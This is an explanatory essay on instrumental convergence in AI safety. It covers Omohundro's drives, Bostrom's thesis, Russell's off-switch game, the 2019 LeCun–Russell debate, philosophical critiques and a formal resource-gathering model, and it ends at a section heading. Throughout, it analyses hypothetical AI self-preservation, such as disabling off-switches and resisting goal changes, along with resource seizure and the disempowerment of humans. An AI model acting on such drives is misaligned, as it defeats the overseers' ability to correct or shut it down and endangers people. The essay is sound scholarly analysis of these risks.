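# Instrumental convergence as a framework for analysing alignment problems, and what formalising it adds

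## The claim that different goals call for the same means

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will find many of the same means useful. Staying in operation and gaining resources would help a machine whether its goal is to play chess, run a company or calculate the digits of pi. The claim matters in AI safety because researchers often have to reason about systems whose goals they do not know, and if the claim holds, they can still predict something about those systems. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, stated the versions of the claim that most later writers start from. Since 2015 several groups have tried to formalise it mathematically.

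The standard example is a robot that fetches coffee. Stuart Russell (2017), a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote on a workshop slide, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." His later slides spell out the argument that the robot must fetch the coffee, cannot do so if it is dead, and therefore must disable its off-switch. Its reason to disable the switch comes entirely from the goal of fetching coffee, not from a programmed fear of death, and almost any other errand would give it the same reason.

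### Agents, goals and rewards

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, applied the idea to any system that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether its builders used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. A final goal is one the agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps achieve the final goal. For the robot, coffee is a final goal and a charged battery is an instrumental one.

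Actions often have uncertain results, so theorists describe an agent's goal with a utility function, which assigns a value to each final outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of those values, weighted by the probability of each outcome. An expected-utility maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose that delivered coffee is worth 1, every other outcome is worth 0, and there is a one-in-ten chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way. Leaving the switch alone then has an expected utility of 0.9. Disabling it has an expected utility of 1 if the robot can do so without putting the delivery at risk. A strict maximiser would disable the switch even if the chance of interruption were one in a million and the gain only a millionth. It would leave the switch alone if tampering endangered the delivery more than the switch did, for instance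 because people confiscate robots that tamper.

Omohundro argued that advanced systems would tend to act as if they maximised expected utility. A theorem in economics implies that an agent which does not act this way can be exploited. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up time and energy without ending up any better off. Omohundro thought that a system able to redesign itself would remove such flaws. Bostrom was more cautious about a related argument, that an agent with incoherent beliefs can be exploited through bets. An agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by leaving some of its beliefs incoherent, and it saves effort.

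Much of the mathematics uses a different model, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. In each state it collects a reward, a number assigned by the reward function. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy maximises the total reward over time. The discount rate, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count towards that total. At 0.5, each step of delay halves a reward's weight. At 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away keeps more than a third of its weight, and at 0 only the next state matters.

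A modeller can represent shutdown as a state from which every action leads back to the same state. A farsighted agent that enters it gives up all the reward it could have received in other states from then on. This is a loss unless the reward function gives the shutdown state the highest reward. A very shortsighted agent may have no reason to care about a shutdown several steps away.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

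Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, set out to show that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro held that goal-seeking systems will have drives to:

- model their own operation and improve themselves
- clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and act as rational economic agents
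- protect their utility functions from modification, and the systems that measure utility from corruption
- protect themselves from harm
- acquire resources and use them efficiently

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) develops Omohundro's running example of a robot that values only winning chess games. The robot would benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. An unplugged robot wins no games, so it also has a reason to stop anyone who keeps trying to unplug it, even by killing them, since its utility function assigns no penalty to murder. These alarming conclusions depend heavily on the qualification that such drives appear "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro proposed counteracting the drives with cooperative goals and with laws and enforcement for machines, but the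 argument does not establish how hard that would be.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposes two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, so an observer cannot infer an agent's goal from its intelligence. The instrumental convergence thesis still allows some prediction. Bostrom called an instrumental value convergent if achieving it "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many final goals and many situations. He held that there are several such values and concluded that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Later critics separately examined this step from what would help an agent to what agents will in fact do.

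Bostrom named five instrumental values: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. For example, most people file a tax return to avoid trouble, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom also hedged more than Omohundro did. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Resources may not be worth the effort to an agent that lacks the technology to gather them easily or turn them into anything useful. Rivals of similar strength complicate the reasoning in ways that Bostrom thought nobody yet understood. Even where the thesis holds, an observer might predict that an agent will try to secure resources but have no idea how it will do so.

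### Using the claim to analyse a safeguard

Researchers in alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend, can use the claim without knowing a system's goal. They ask which means would serve most of the goals the system might have, then check whether a proposed safeguard takes away any of those means. If it does, the system has a reason to work against the safeguard under most of those goals, so the safeguard is a poor one if it works only when the system leaves it alone.

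Staying switched on is the simplest example of a means that most goals call for. Whether a system's goal is to make coffee, win at chess or compute the digits of pi, it usually achieves less of that goal when it is off. Operators can therefore rely on an off switch only if the system cannot interfere with it or has some reason not to.

The analyst can then look for conditions under which a system would have little or no reason to stay on. A system that has finished its task might have no reason to, although Bostrom noted that an agent told to make 32 paperclips could keep checking indefinitely that it had made 32, so long as no other action served its goal better. A program with copies running elsewhere may lose little when one copy stops. An agent could also value being off for its own sake.

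The most studied response is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* models a human who can press a robot's off switch and a robot that can disable it. It shows that the robot has an incentive to disable the switch if it takes its reward function for granted, as agents are traditionally assumed to do. Russell's proposal drops that assumption. His robot aims to satisfy human preferences, is uncertain what they are, and treats human behaviour as evidence about them. If a person reaches for the switch, the robot therefore has reason to think it has misjudged its task. According to Russell, the best solutions in this model include asking permission and allowing people to switch the robot off. Here the analysis traced the problem to a particular design assumption that engineers could change.

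A system may resist changes to its goal, which is a problem for developers who plan to deploy it and correct the goal later if it turns out badly. Omohundro imagined someone altering a chess-playing robot so that it valued checkers as well. The robot would judge this change by its current goal, and since valuing checkers would lead it to play less chess, it has a reason to resist. Bostrom made the general argument that an agent is more likely to advance its present final goals in the future if it still has them. This argument does not extend to instrumental goals, which an agent will revise whenever it learns something relevant. Bostrom considered preserving goals even more basic than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself to another machine has little need of any particular body.

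An agent's tendency to preserve its goals has more exceptions than the case of the switch. Omohundro mentioned a utility function that refers to its own stored value, and one so large that parts of it are not worth storing. He credited Carl Shulman with a third exception, in which an agent visibly adopts a taste for retaliation to deter attackers. Bostrom added that an agent might come to value keeping its promises, and let others verify the change, so that they would trust it in a bargain.

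Omohundro pointed out in 2013 that a system can accept a new goal when the alternative is worse by the standard of its old one. If a chess robot must choose between playing some checkers and being shut down permanently, it will get to play more chess by accepting the checkers. Whether a system resists correction therefore depends on what its operators will do if it refuses, and a threat of shutdown is effective only if the off switch works. An analyst who studies correction and shutdown separately will miss this connection.

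### The exchange of 2019

Omohundro thought the argument simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew to explain to friends. But in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled that some people at his lectures reacted to it by standing up, red in the face, and screaming.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun (2019) argued that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. They argued that animals have a survival instinct because evolution gave them one, and that AI did not evolve. LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, posted the article on Facebook in September 2019, and several well-known researchers debated it with him there. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* is a transcript of the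 thread.

Russell replied with a toy MDP. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human has a small probability of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The optimal policy includes pressing the button. The agent needs no hatred or survival instinct to do this, and Russell called the point "a simple mathematical observation".

LeCun replied that the robot's interest in survival disappears once it has delivered the coffee. He said that only very stupid designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, and only incompetent ones would leave themselves no way of adding terms later. He also argued that the machine would remain physically vulnerable however intelligent it was, and that a second machine built solely to neutralise it would win, given similar computing resources. Zador questioned whether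 switching off humans was optimal. He argued that attacking humans would risk retaliation, and that a robot too powerful to fear retaliation would have endless other ways of protecting itself, such as a force field around the switch. He guessed that the scenarios in which killing all humans is the best strategy form a set close to "measure 0", the mathematical term for a negligible share. Russell answered that switching off the human *was* optimal in the MDP he had defined. He added that a robot nobody could ever switch off was one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid.

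Russell, Zador and LeCun were partly answering different questions. Russell had shown that an agent with no survival instinct can have a reason to disable a human, which takes only one example to show. Zador was asking how often such situations arise, and LeCun whether anyone would build such a machine. On LeCun's question, Russell pointed to Facebook, which had given its platform the objective of maximising clicks and later abandoned it as the wrong one. LeCun took the same episode as evidence that people correct objectives when bad effects emerge. Omohundro's checkers argument applies to this reply, since a capable agent may have a reason to resist the correction. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher, raised a similar concern when he warned of systems able to foil attempts to set their objectives. LeCun also objected that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous, because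 engineers trained each one in advance and it then carried out its task without regard to the objective.

Bengio thought the dispute was about whether people could handle value misalignment, the gap between a system's objective and what people want. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell might not. Nobody in the thread had a way to estimate that chance.

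Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, had been trying since that summer to prove that instrumental convergence exists, and he regretted having no paper ready to show the participants. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, he later called the exchange "really, really confused". He thought the participants should have specified an environment, stated their beliefs about the agent's possible objectives, and debated how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or that an agent learns to seek it. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) cited both sides and offered their theory to clarify the discussion. They proved that in Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

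A result of this kind is more relevant to Zador's question than to LeCun's. It can help show whether Russell's toy example is contrived or typical of a large class of environments. LeCun's case rested on engineers choosing reward functions sensibly and correcting their mistakes, and a formal result cannot show which reward functions they will choose. Turner reported that the formal work had left him much less confused about instrumental convergence, but he developed it, and others may not find it as helpful. The mathematics might clarify the concept enough for people who talked past one another in 2019 to say where they disagree. Or it might mainly give researchers a framework for further analysis, with its own assumptions to dispute.

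## What prose analysis makes clear, and what mathematics could add

Philosophers have examined instrumental convergence closely in ordinary language. Their work is the baseline for judging the mathematics, because a theorem adds little if someone could make the same point just as clearly in a paragraph.

### Three claims in one sentence

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's one-sentence statement of the thesis into two claims and adds a stronger one, which he thinks arguments for an AI catastrophe need:

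- The realisation claim (Thorstad's "Goal Realization"): some means would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.
- The pursuit claim ("Goal Pursuit"): a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means.
- The catastrophic pursuit claim ("Catastrophic Goal Pursuit"): a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

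The realisation claim is about goals, whereas the pursuit claim is about agents, which usually have several goals at once. Thorstad has no doubt that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He may sometimes compromise on these values, but he would not abandon them even for a great deal of money.

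The same point holds for an expected-utility maximiser. Suppose the money in the bank is worth 10 to Thorstad and the harm of a robbery minus 1,000. Money still helps with many of his goals, but robbing the bank leaves him 990 worse off by his own standards. Omohundro's chess robot values only chess, so it would subtract nothing for the harm. The example shows that the pursuit claim does not follow from the realisation claim alone. It leaves open how many artificial agents would have goals that compete with gaining money or power, and how much weight they would give those goals.

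The catastrophic pursuit claim concerns degree. Most people pursue money to some extent, but far fewer pursue it in ways that greatly harm others, and very few seek total and permanent control over humanity. Thorstad argues that this is partly because most people find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing, and not only because they expect to fail. The orthogonality thesis gives a reason not to assume that machines would find it unappealing too. But defenders of the catastrophic pursuit claim still have to argue for it, because the usefulness of power does not show how much of it an agent will seek or what the agent will sacrifice to get it.

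### Where each claim enters the case for AI risk

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, set out one of the leading arguments for existential risk from AI in a 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In Thorstad's version, which adds the labels, Carlsmith holds that by 2070:

1. Possibility: it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with the relevant power and agency.
2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build them.
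3. Alignment Difficulty: it will be much harder to build aligned systems of this kind than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Power-Seeking: some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. Disempowerment: the problem will grow until humanity is fully disempowered.
6. Catastrophe: this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, while Thorstad states them unconditionally.

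Possibility and Incentives are claims about technology and economics, and they don't need instrumental convergence. Alignment Difficulty is the first premise that uses the realisation claim. According to Thorstad, people defend that premise by arguing that it is hard to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable. They defend Power-Seeking by arguing, similarly, that power is valuable to agents with many different goals. But Power-Seeking is a premise about what systems will do, so it needs the pursuit claim, and showing that power is useful is not enough to establish that. Thorstad holds that Disempowerment and Catastrophe need the catastrophic pursuit claim, because an agent can seek some power without seeking enough to disempower everyone.

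Carlsmith's wording may require less than Thorstad suggests. Power-Seeking is the claim that "some" misaligned systems will seek power, while the catastrophic pursuit claim is about a wide range of intelligent agents. Carlsmith's premises could still be true if only a few kinds of agent were dangerous in this way, as long as companies built and deployed one of them. Defending the premises this way would require evidence about the systems that companies actually build. That would give up much of the appeal of instrumental convergence, which was supposed to support predictions about agents whose goals nobody knows.

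A common informal argument for the catastrophic pursuit claim is that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that misaligned agents would probably pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad replies that the word "misaligned" covers too much. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, but it would hardly threaten humanity. The argument works only if the misalignment is far worse. An agent might give much too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, which Thorstad calls "catastrophic underweighting". Or it might value some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that harm, which he calls "rapid swamping".

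Thorstad accepts that training can produce the wrong goals. Developers may reward a proxy for what they want. One agent, rewarded for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. A goal may also fit the training environment but fail elsewhere. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, also came to value keys for their own sake, and where there were plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. But these were very simple systems, and Thorstad thinks that more capable ones, trained on a much wider range of situations, will go wrong less often and less badly. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, as the machine does in one of Russell's thought experiments. The model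 refused and gave moral reasons.

This exchange is weak evidence about what a powerful agent would do. It shows that GPT-4o could recognise an obviously monstrous plan and say what was wrong with it. Thorstad himself remarks that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would not help itself by saying so. We would therefore expect a refusal in conversation both from a system with good goals and from a capable system hiding bad ones. Thorstad's argument is stronger when he says that the tomato and key examples come nowhere near the severity that the catastrophic pursuit claim requires.

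### What it means to promote a goal

Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions the realisation claim, at least for dangerous means. Almost every philosopher agrees that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. For example, someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella if it would keep the rain off. Bostrom's argument requires that acquiring extreme levels of physical resources would promote almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have. Sharadin argues that nobody can assess that claim without an account of what "promote" means.

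Bostrom's wording suggests that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but philosophers have found it difficult to say what the action should be compared with. One proposal compares it with doing nothing, but then doing nothing can never promote a goal, even for a job applicant who will get the post only by keeping quiet. Another compares the action with not performing it. Suppose the applicant is certain to get the job if he writes to either the chair of the department or the dean, and would write to the dean if he didn't write to the chair. On this proposal, writing to the chair does not promote his goal, although it guarantees the job.

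A third proposal compares the chance of success just before the action with the chance just after it. Sharadin's counterexample is an academic named Artie who wants tenure. He has an 88 per cent chance of publishing regularly, which would give him a 95 per cent chance of tenure. He has a 10 per cent chance of publishing sporadically, which would give him a 75 per cent chance, and a 2 per cent chance of publishing nothing, in which case he would almost certainly be denied tenure. Before he decides, his overall chance of tenure is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001, or about 91 per cent. If he then decides to publish sporadically, his chance falls to 75 per cent. The proposal therefore implies that publishing sporadically works against his goal, although it is far better than publishing nothing.

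Sharadin's solution, which he developed with Finnur Dellsén, is to name the alternative every time. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal G if and only if

Pr(G | A) > Pr(G | B),

where Pr(G | A) is the probability of achieving G if the agent does A. Publishing sporadically promotes Artie's goal when the alternative is publishing nothing, and does not when the alternative is publishing regularly.

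The change affects arguments that sound alarming. A man named Brett is more likely to achieve almost any goal if he cooks and eats people rather than poison, but this is a reason to fear him only if he is likely to have just those two options. Sharadin applies the same reasoning to resources. Acquiring extreme levels of resources rather than none would plausibly promote almost any goal, but an agent rarely has only those two options, and people could make the situation rarer still by guaranteeing every agent a basic income. Sharadin rejects the worrying claim that acquiring extreme rather than moderate levels would promote almost any goal. If he wants a stick of gum from the corner shop, he is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. A person who wants to belong to the middle class would do worse with the million.

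Sharadin also considers a theory on which an action promotes a goal by making the world fit it better, whether or not the goal becomes more likely. Counting one more grain of sand brings the world closer to the goal of counting them all. Buying a warehouse of equipment does not, since equipment is not part of the goal, so on this theory most resources do not promote most goals. But the theory also seems to imply that preparation never promotes a goal, even when it plainly helps. Sharadin notes that its defenders usually add a condition about probability, which again requires naming an alternative.

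Sharadin expects his critics to raise open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, which an agent could always use more resources to advance. He replies first that Bostrom would have to show that superintelligent agents are likely to have such goals, even though the argument was supposed to work for almost any goal. His second reply is that having resources is different from trying to get them. He would happily have many millions of dollars, for example, but would rather not pursue them. Trying to acquire extreme levels of resources is harder than trying to acquire modest ones and can fail in more damaging ways, so even an agent with an open-ended goal may do better by aiming lower.

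The reply about open-ended goals is more damaging, because answering it requires evidence that the original argument does not contain. The reply about pursuit is weaker for more capable agents. A human who sets out to become a billionaire runs serious risks, but a more capable system might acquire resources with less effort and risk.

The gum example is also less decisive than it looks. It works because the agent must buy the gum immediately, so extra resources have no time to become useful. If the agent had a year, a little more money might protect it against a price rise or the shop closing, and even a tiny improvement matters to a strict expected-utility maximiser. Whether the agent would seek the money then depends on whether that improvement outweighs the risk of pursuing it. We can describe this trade-off in prose, but resolving it requires a model with probabilities.

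### Whether an agent has reason to keep its goals

Omohundro and Bostrom counted preserving one's final goals among the convergent means. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person is instrumentally rational insofar as she "adopts suitable means to her ends". Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent can drop a goal without violating this standard.

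One example from *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, simplified by a critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper, illustrates the argument. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press it. On the second day she stops painting, but by then she no longer wants a blue wall, so she isn't neglecting the means to anything she wants. On this account, there is no time at which Marian has the goal and fails to act on it.

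The critic replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and knows that the wall won't be blue unless she keeps wanting it. Keeping the goal is therefore a means to achieving it, and she declines to take that means. Southan and his co-authors had anticipated this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means to its end. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent can then fail only after giving up the goal, by a standard it no longer has. The critic answered that instrumental irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, regardless of when the resulting failure occurs.

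The critic's argument seems stronger. A woman who throws away a brush tonight that she will need tomorrow is making a mistake tonight, and treating goals differently needs a justification beyond the fact that the goal will be gone. Southan's position is also narrower than the title suggests. In the discussion he said that preserving a goal normally makes its achievement more likely and is usually rational, and that he claimed only that abandoning it is not irrational. So he accepts the realisation claim for goal preservation, but denies that rationality alone is enough to get from it to the pursuit claim.

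Some commenters tried to locate the disagreement by writing down what the agent maximises. Petr, one of the commenters, imagined two actions that each produce ten paperclips, one of which also changes the agent's goal from paperclips to cakes. An agent that counts only the paperclips from its next action has no preference between the two. An agent that counts all the paperclips it will make over its lifetime avoids the change, because it would stop making paperclips. Another commenter distinguished between two quantities:

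- E[Σₜ V₀(sₜ)], the expected total value of all future states, judged by the agent's present values V₀
- E[Σₜ Vₜ(sₜ)], the same total with each state judged by whatever values Vₜ the agent has at that time

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, and E is the average over what might happen. An agent that maximises the total as judged by its present values has a reason to protect those values. An agent that maximises the total as judged by its values at each time would, if it could, immediately give itself values that were very easy to satisfy. A commenter pointed out that Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved results about both kinds of agent in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*.

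Southan did not accept that either description captured his argument, which was about what rationality permits, not what agents would do. The two formulas still show that "the agent pursues its goal" doesn't specify which version of the goal the agent uses to judge the future. Omohundro's chess robot resists switching to checkers because he had it judge the future by its present goal.

One commenter argued that developers are likely to build agents that judge the future by their present values, because people are roughly like this, current AI systems seem somewhat like it, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that are not. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it is a different argument from Omohundro and Bostrom's. It relies on evidence about people and existing machines, whereas they wanted a thesis that would also cover a superintelligence unlike anything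 known today.

### What a formal version could add

None of these distinctions required a theorem. Thorstad separated the realisation and pursuit claims by reading Bostrom's sentence carefully, although he also cites formal work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. Sharadin's contrastive account uses one inequality and no proof. To be worth the effort, formalisation must do more than draw distinctions like these.

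The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave a classic account of what that might be. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he described explication, in which a theorist replaces a vague concept with an exact one. "Warm" is vague, and two people may disagree about whether a room is warm. Temperature is an exact replacement that they can measure. Carnap did not ask whether a replacement was true, since a vague concept has no precise meaning for it to match. He judged it by four standards:

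- similarity: people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one
- exactness: explicit rules govern its use
- fruitfulness: it appears in many general statements, such as scientific laws or theorems
- simplicity: it is as simple as the other three standards allow

A new concept need not be very similar to the one it replaces. Carnap's example was the zoologists' concept of fish, which excludes whales although people once called them fish. The narrower concept is useful because zoologists can make many more general statements that hold for every animal it covers.

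Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Erich Reck (2017), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, argue that a formal concept's similarity to the informal one conflicts with its fruitfulness. A formal concept very close to the informal one is unlikely to teach anyone much, but if it departs further, it may lead to surprising results, and a critic can ask whether the results are still about the original subject. Dutilh Novaes and Reck still think formalisation is worthwhile, because it can help people discover things they would not have found by intuition.

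The word "power" shows how this tension could affect instrumental convergence. In Carlsmith's argument it means power over humans. A mathematician might define it as an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals, which is easier to put into a theorem. But an agent could increase its power in this sense by learning to read, which need not give it power over humans. Thorstad objects to the existing theorems on similar grounds.

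Carnap's standards suggest five questions about the formal work. The first is based on exactness, and the other four are based on different ways of being fruitful.

1. Does it separate claims that people had run together? Thorstad's three claims set a high bar here, since he drew them in prose. The two formulas in the debate about Marian show how notation can help, because writing V₀ or Vₜ forces the writer to choose.
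2. Does it state sufficient conditions? Bostrom wrote of "a wide range" of goals and situations, and Omohundro of drives that appear "unless explicitly counteracted". A theorem should say which goals, which environments and which agents it covers, so that a reader can check whether a given case is among them.
3. Does it correct false beliefs? Someone trying to prove a claim may find a counterexample or discover that the proof needs an extra assumption. Prose can do this too, as Artie's chances of tenure show, so the stronger evidence would be a mistake that survived careful discussion and came to light only in the mathematics.
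4. Does it carry over to new cases? A definition made for one toy environment is more valuable if it also supports results about other environments, or about agents that learn imperfectly.
5. Does it yield something measurable? Temperature made thermometers useful. A measure of power would be similarly useful if researchers could calculate it for an actual agent and learn something about how that agent behaves.

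Similarity applies to all five. A theorem may separate claims, state its conditions exactly and extend to many environments, and still contribute little to the debate about AI if "power" as it is defined in the theorem is too unlike the power that people were worried about. Simplicity matters less, but it is a reason to prefer a plain argument, such as Russell's coffee robot, wherever that argument already settles the question.

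## A first model: an agent that gathers resources from regions

One of the earliest mathematical models of instrumental convergence came from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, and Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI announced the model in *New paper* (2015) as a way to make Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments more precise and to test them in simple settings. Their paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), warned that its theorems would seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's arguments obvious.

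They also wanted to give both sides of existing disputes something definite to argue about. The physicist Frank Tipler had claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. The AI researcher Mark Waser had argued that intelligent systems would have to become ethical, because cooperation and trade are also useful for most goals.

### The rules of the model

The model divides the universe into regions, each of which is in some state. A single agent acts in all the regions at once and has a stock of resources. At each time step:

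1. The agent divides some or all of its resources among the regions.
2. It chooses an action in each region. Some actions are possible only with certain resources, but halting needs none, so the agent always has at least one option.
3. Each region moves to a new state, which depends only on its old state and the agent's action there.
4. Each region returns a set of resources to the agent, which may be smaller or larger than what the agent put in. These resources, and any that the agent held back, make up its stock for the next step.

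A resource is anything that makes further actions possible, such as energy, matter or a technology. A modeller can represent space travel, for instance, by giving the agent no effective actions in a distant region until it has obtained and spent the resources needed to get there.

The agent cares only about how the regions end up. Its utility function gives each region's final state a value, and the total is the sum over the regions:

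U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

where sᵢ is the final state of region i. Resources do not appear in this formula, so the agent gets no value from owning them. It compares every plan that the rules allow and carries out one with the highest total. If it gives every state of a region the same value, it is indifferent to that region, and whatever it does there is purely a means to something elsewhere.

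### When the agent takes resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if each of its actions returns at least the resources it used and some action returns more. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it. The definition does not allow a temporary loss, so strictly the panels fit it only if a single time step is long enough to include both building them and recovering the energy.

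Suppose that people live in region h. The main theorem compares three quantities:

- u is the most value the agent can get from all the other regions without taking anything from h.
- U(b) is the value it gets from those regions under some plan b that uses resources from h.
- Δuₕ is the difference in value, to the agent, between the best and worst states of h.

Suppose also that a cheap lunch in h would supply the resources that b needs from there, and would not tie up any that b needs elsewhere. Then if

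U(b) > u + Δuₕ,

every optimal plan takes new resources from h.

The proof compares the worst case under plan b, in which h ends up in the state the agent values least, with the best case if the agent takes nothing from h. In that best case, the agent gets u from the other regions and h ends up in the state the agent values most. The agent therefore loses at most Δuₕ in h by following plan b, so taking the resources is better if the plan gains more than that elsewhere.

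For an agent that is indifferent to h, Δuₕ is 0, so any gain elsewhere is enough. If the resources would bring no gain, Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove only that at least one optimal plan takes them. The agent may take them or not, since it has no reason to prefer either.

The theorem's conditions fail if extracting the resources takes more resources than it yields, which could happen if the people in h defend themselves well. Zador's point about retaliation fits into the model here. The conditions also fail if the agent can already achieve everything it wants in the other regions, or if it cares more about the state of h than about what it could gain elsewhere. But none of these failures guarantees that the agent will leave h alone. An agent that cares a lot about h may still take resources from it if doing so doesn't make h worse by the agent's standards.

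The theorem also doesn't establish how much the agent will take. Its conclusion holds even if the agent takes only one new item, which it might get by trading. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources", but that stronger claim needs the further assumption that the agent always has a valuable use for more.

This assumption matters for the reply to Tipler. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that abundant resources elsewhere would not protect the Earth, because the agent could take those and the Earth's as well. A square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the average square metre holds on the order of 100 million joules in biomass. To show that a machine indifferent to people would leave them alone, Tipler would have to show that this energy is not worth collecting. The reply works for an agent that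 can always do more with more energy, but not for one whose goal can be fully achieved with what it finds in the asteroid belt.

They reply to Waser that an indifferent agent will trade with people only as long as trade is the best way to get resources from them. Trade may well be the best way while people and the agent have similar power. If the agent gained a way to get far more by rearranging the region, it would do that instead.

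### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorem with a toy example. Every region is a row of m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. 0 and 1 represent two orderly arrangements of matter, and X represents disorder. At each step the agent can burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0. The agent values each region i at wᵢ times the number of 1s there at the end, where the weight wᵢ is zero or more.

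Suppose the agent gives region h a weight of 0 and every other region a positive weight. If the other regions contain at least m zeros at the start, every optimal plan burns all the bits in h, or all but one. To see why, imagine a plan that leaves two bits of h unburned. If another region still contains a 0, the agent could burn one of those two bits and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If none does, the agent must have burned at least one bit outside h, because h supplied too little energy to convert m zeros. It would have done better to keep that bit and burn the two in h, using one to replace the lost energy and the other, if necessary, to turn the kept bit into a 1.

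A small case shows how the threshold works. Suppose there are only two regions, each with ten bits. One is a factory, where all the bits are 0 and every 1 would be worth 1 to the agent. The other is h, where all the bits are already 1 and each is worth wₕ. If the agent takes nothing from h, the best it can do is burn five factory bits and use the energy to turn the other five into 1s, so u is 5. If it burns all of h, it can turn all ten factory bits into 1s, so U(b) is 10. Since h could end up with anything from no 1s to ten, Δuₕ is 10wₕ. The condition in the theorem is then

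10 > 5 + 10wₕ,

which holds whenever wₕ is less than 0.5. At a weight of 0.4, burning h gives a total of 10, while leaving it alone gives 5 + 4 = 9. At 0.6, leaving it alone gives 5 + 6 = 11, so the agent does not touch it.

But the weight of 0.6 protects h only because h is already in the state the agent likes best. Suppose instead that five of its bits are 0, and the people who live there want them to stay 0. The agent's best plan is now to burn all five 0s and one of the 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that if h has any positive weight, every optimal plan leaves at most one 0 there. An agent that cares about the region has a reason to rearrange it, and a higher weight makes that reason stronger.

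### What the model makes exact, and what it assumes

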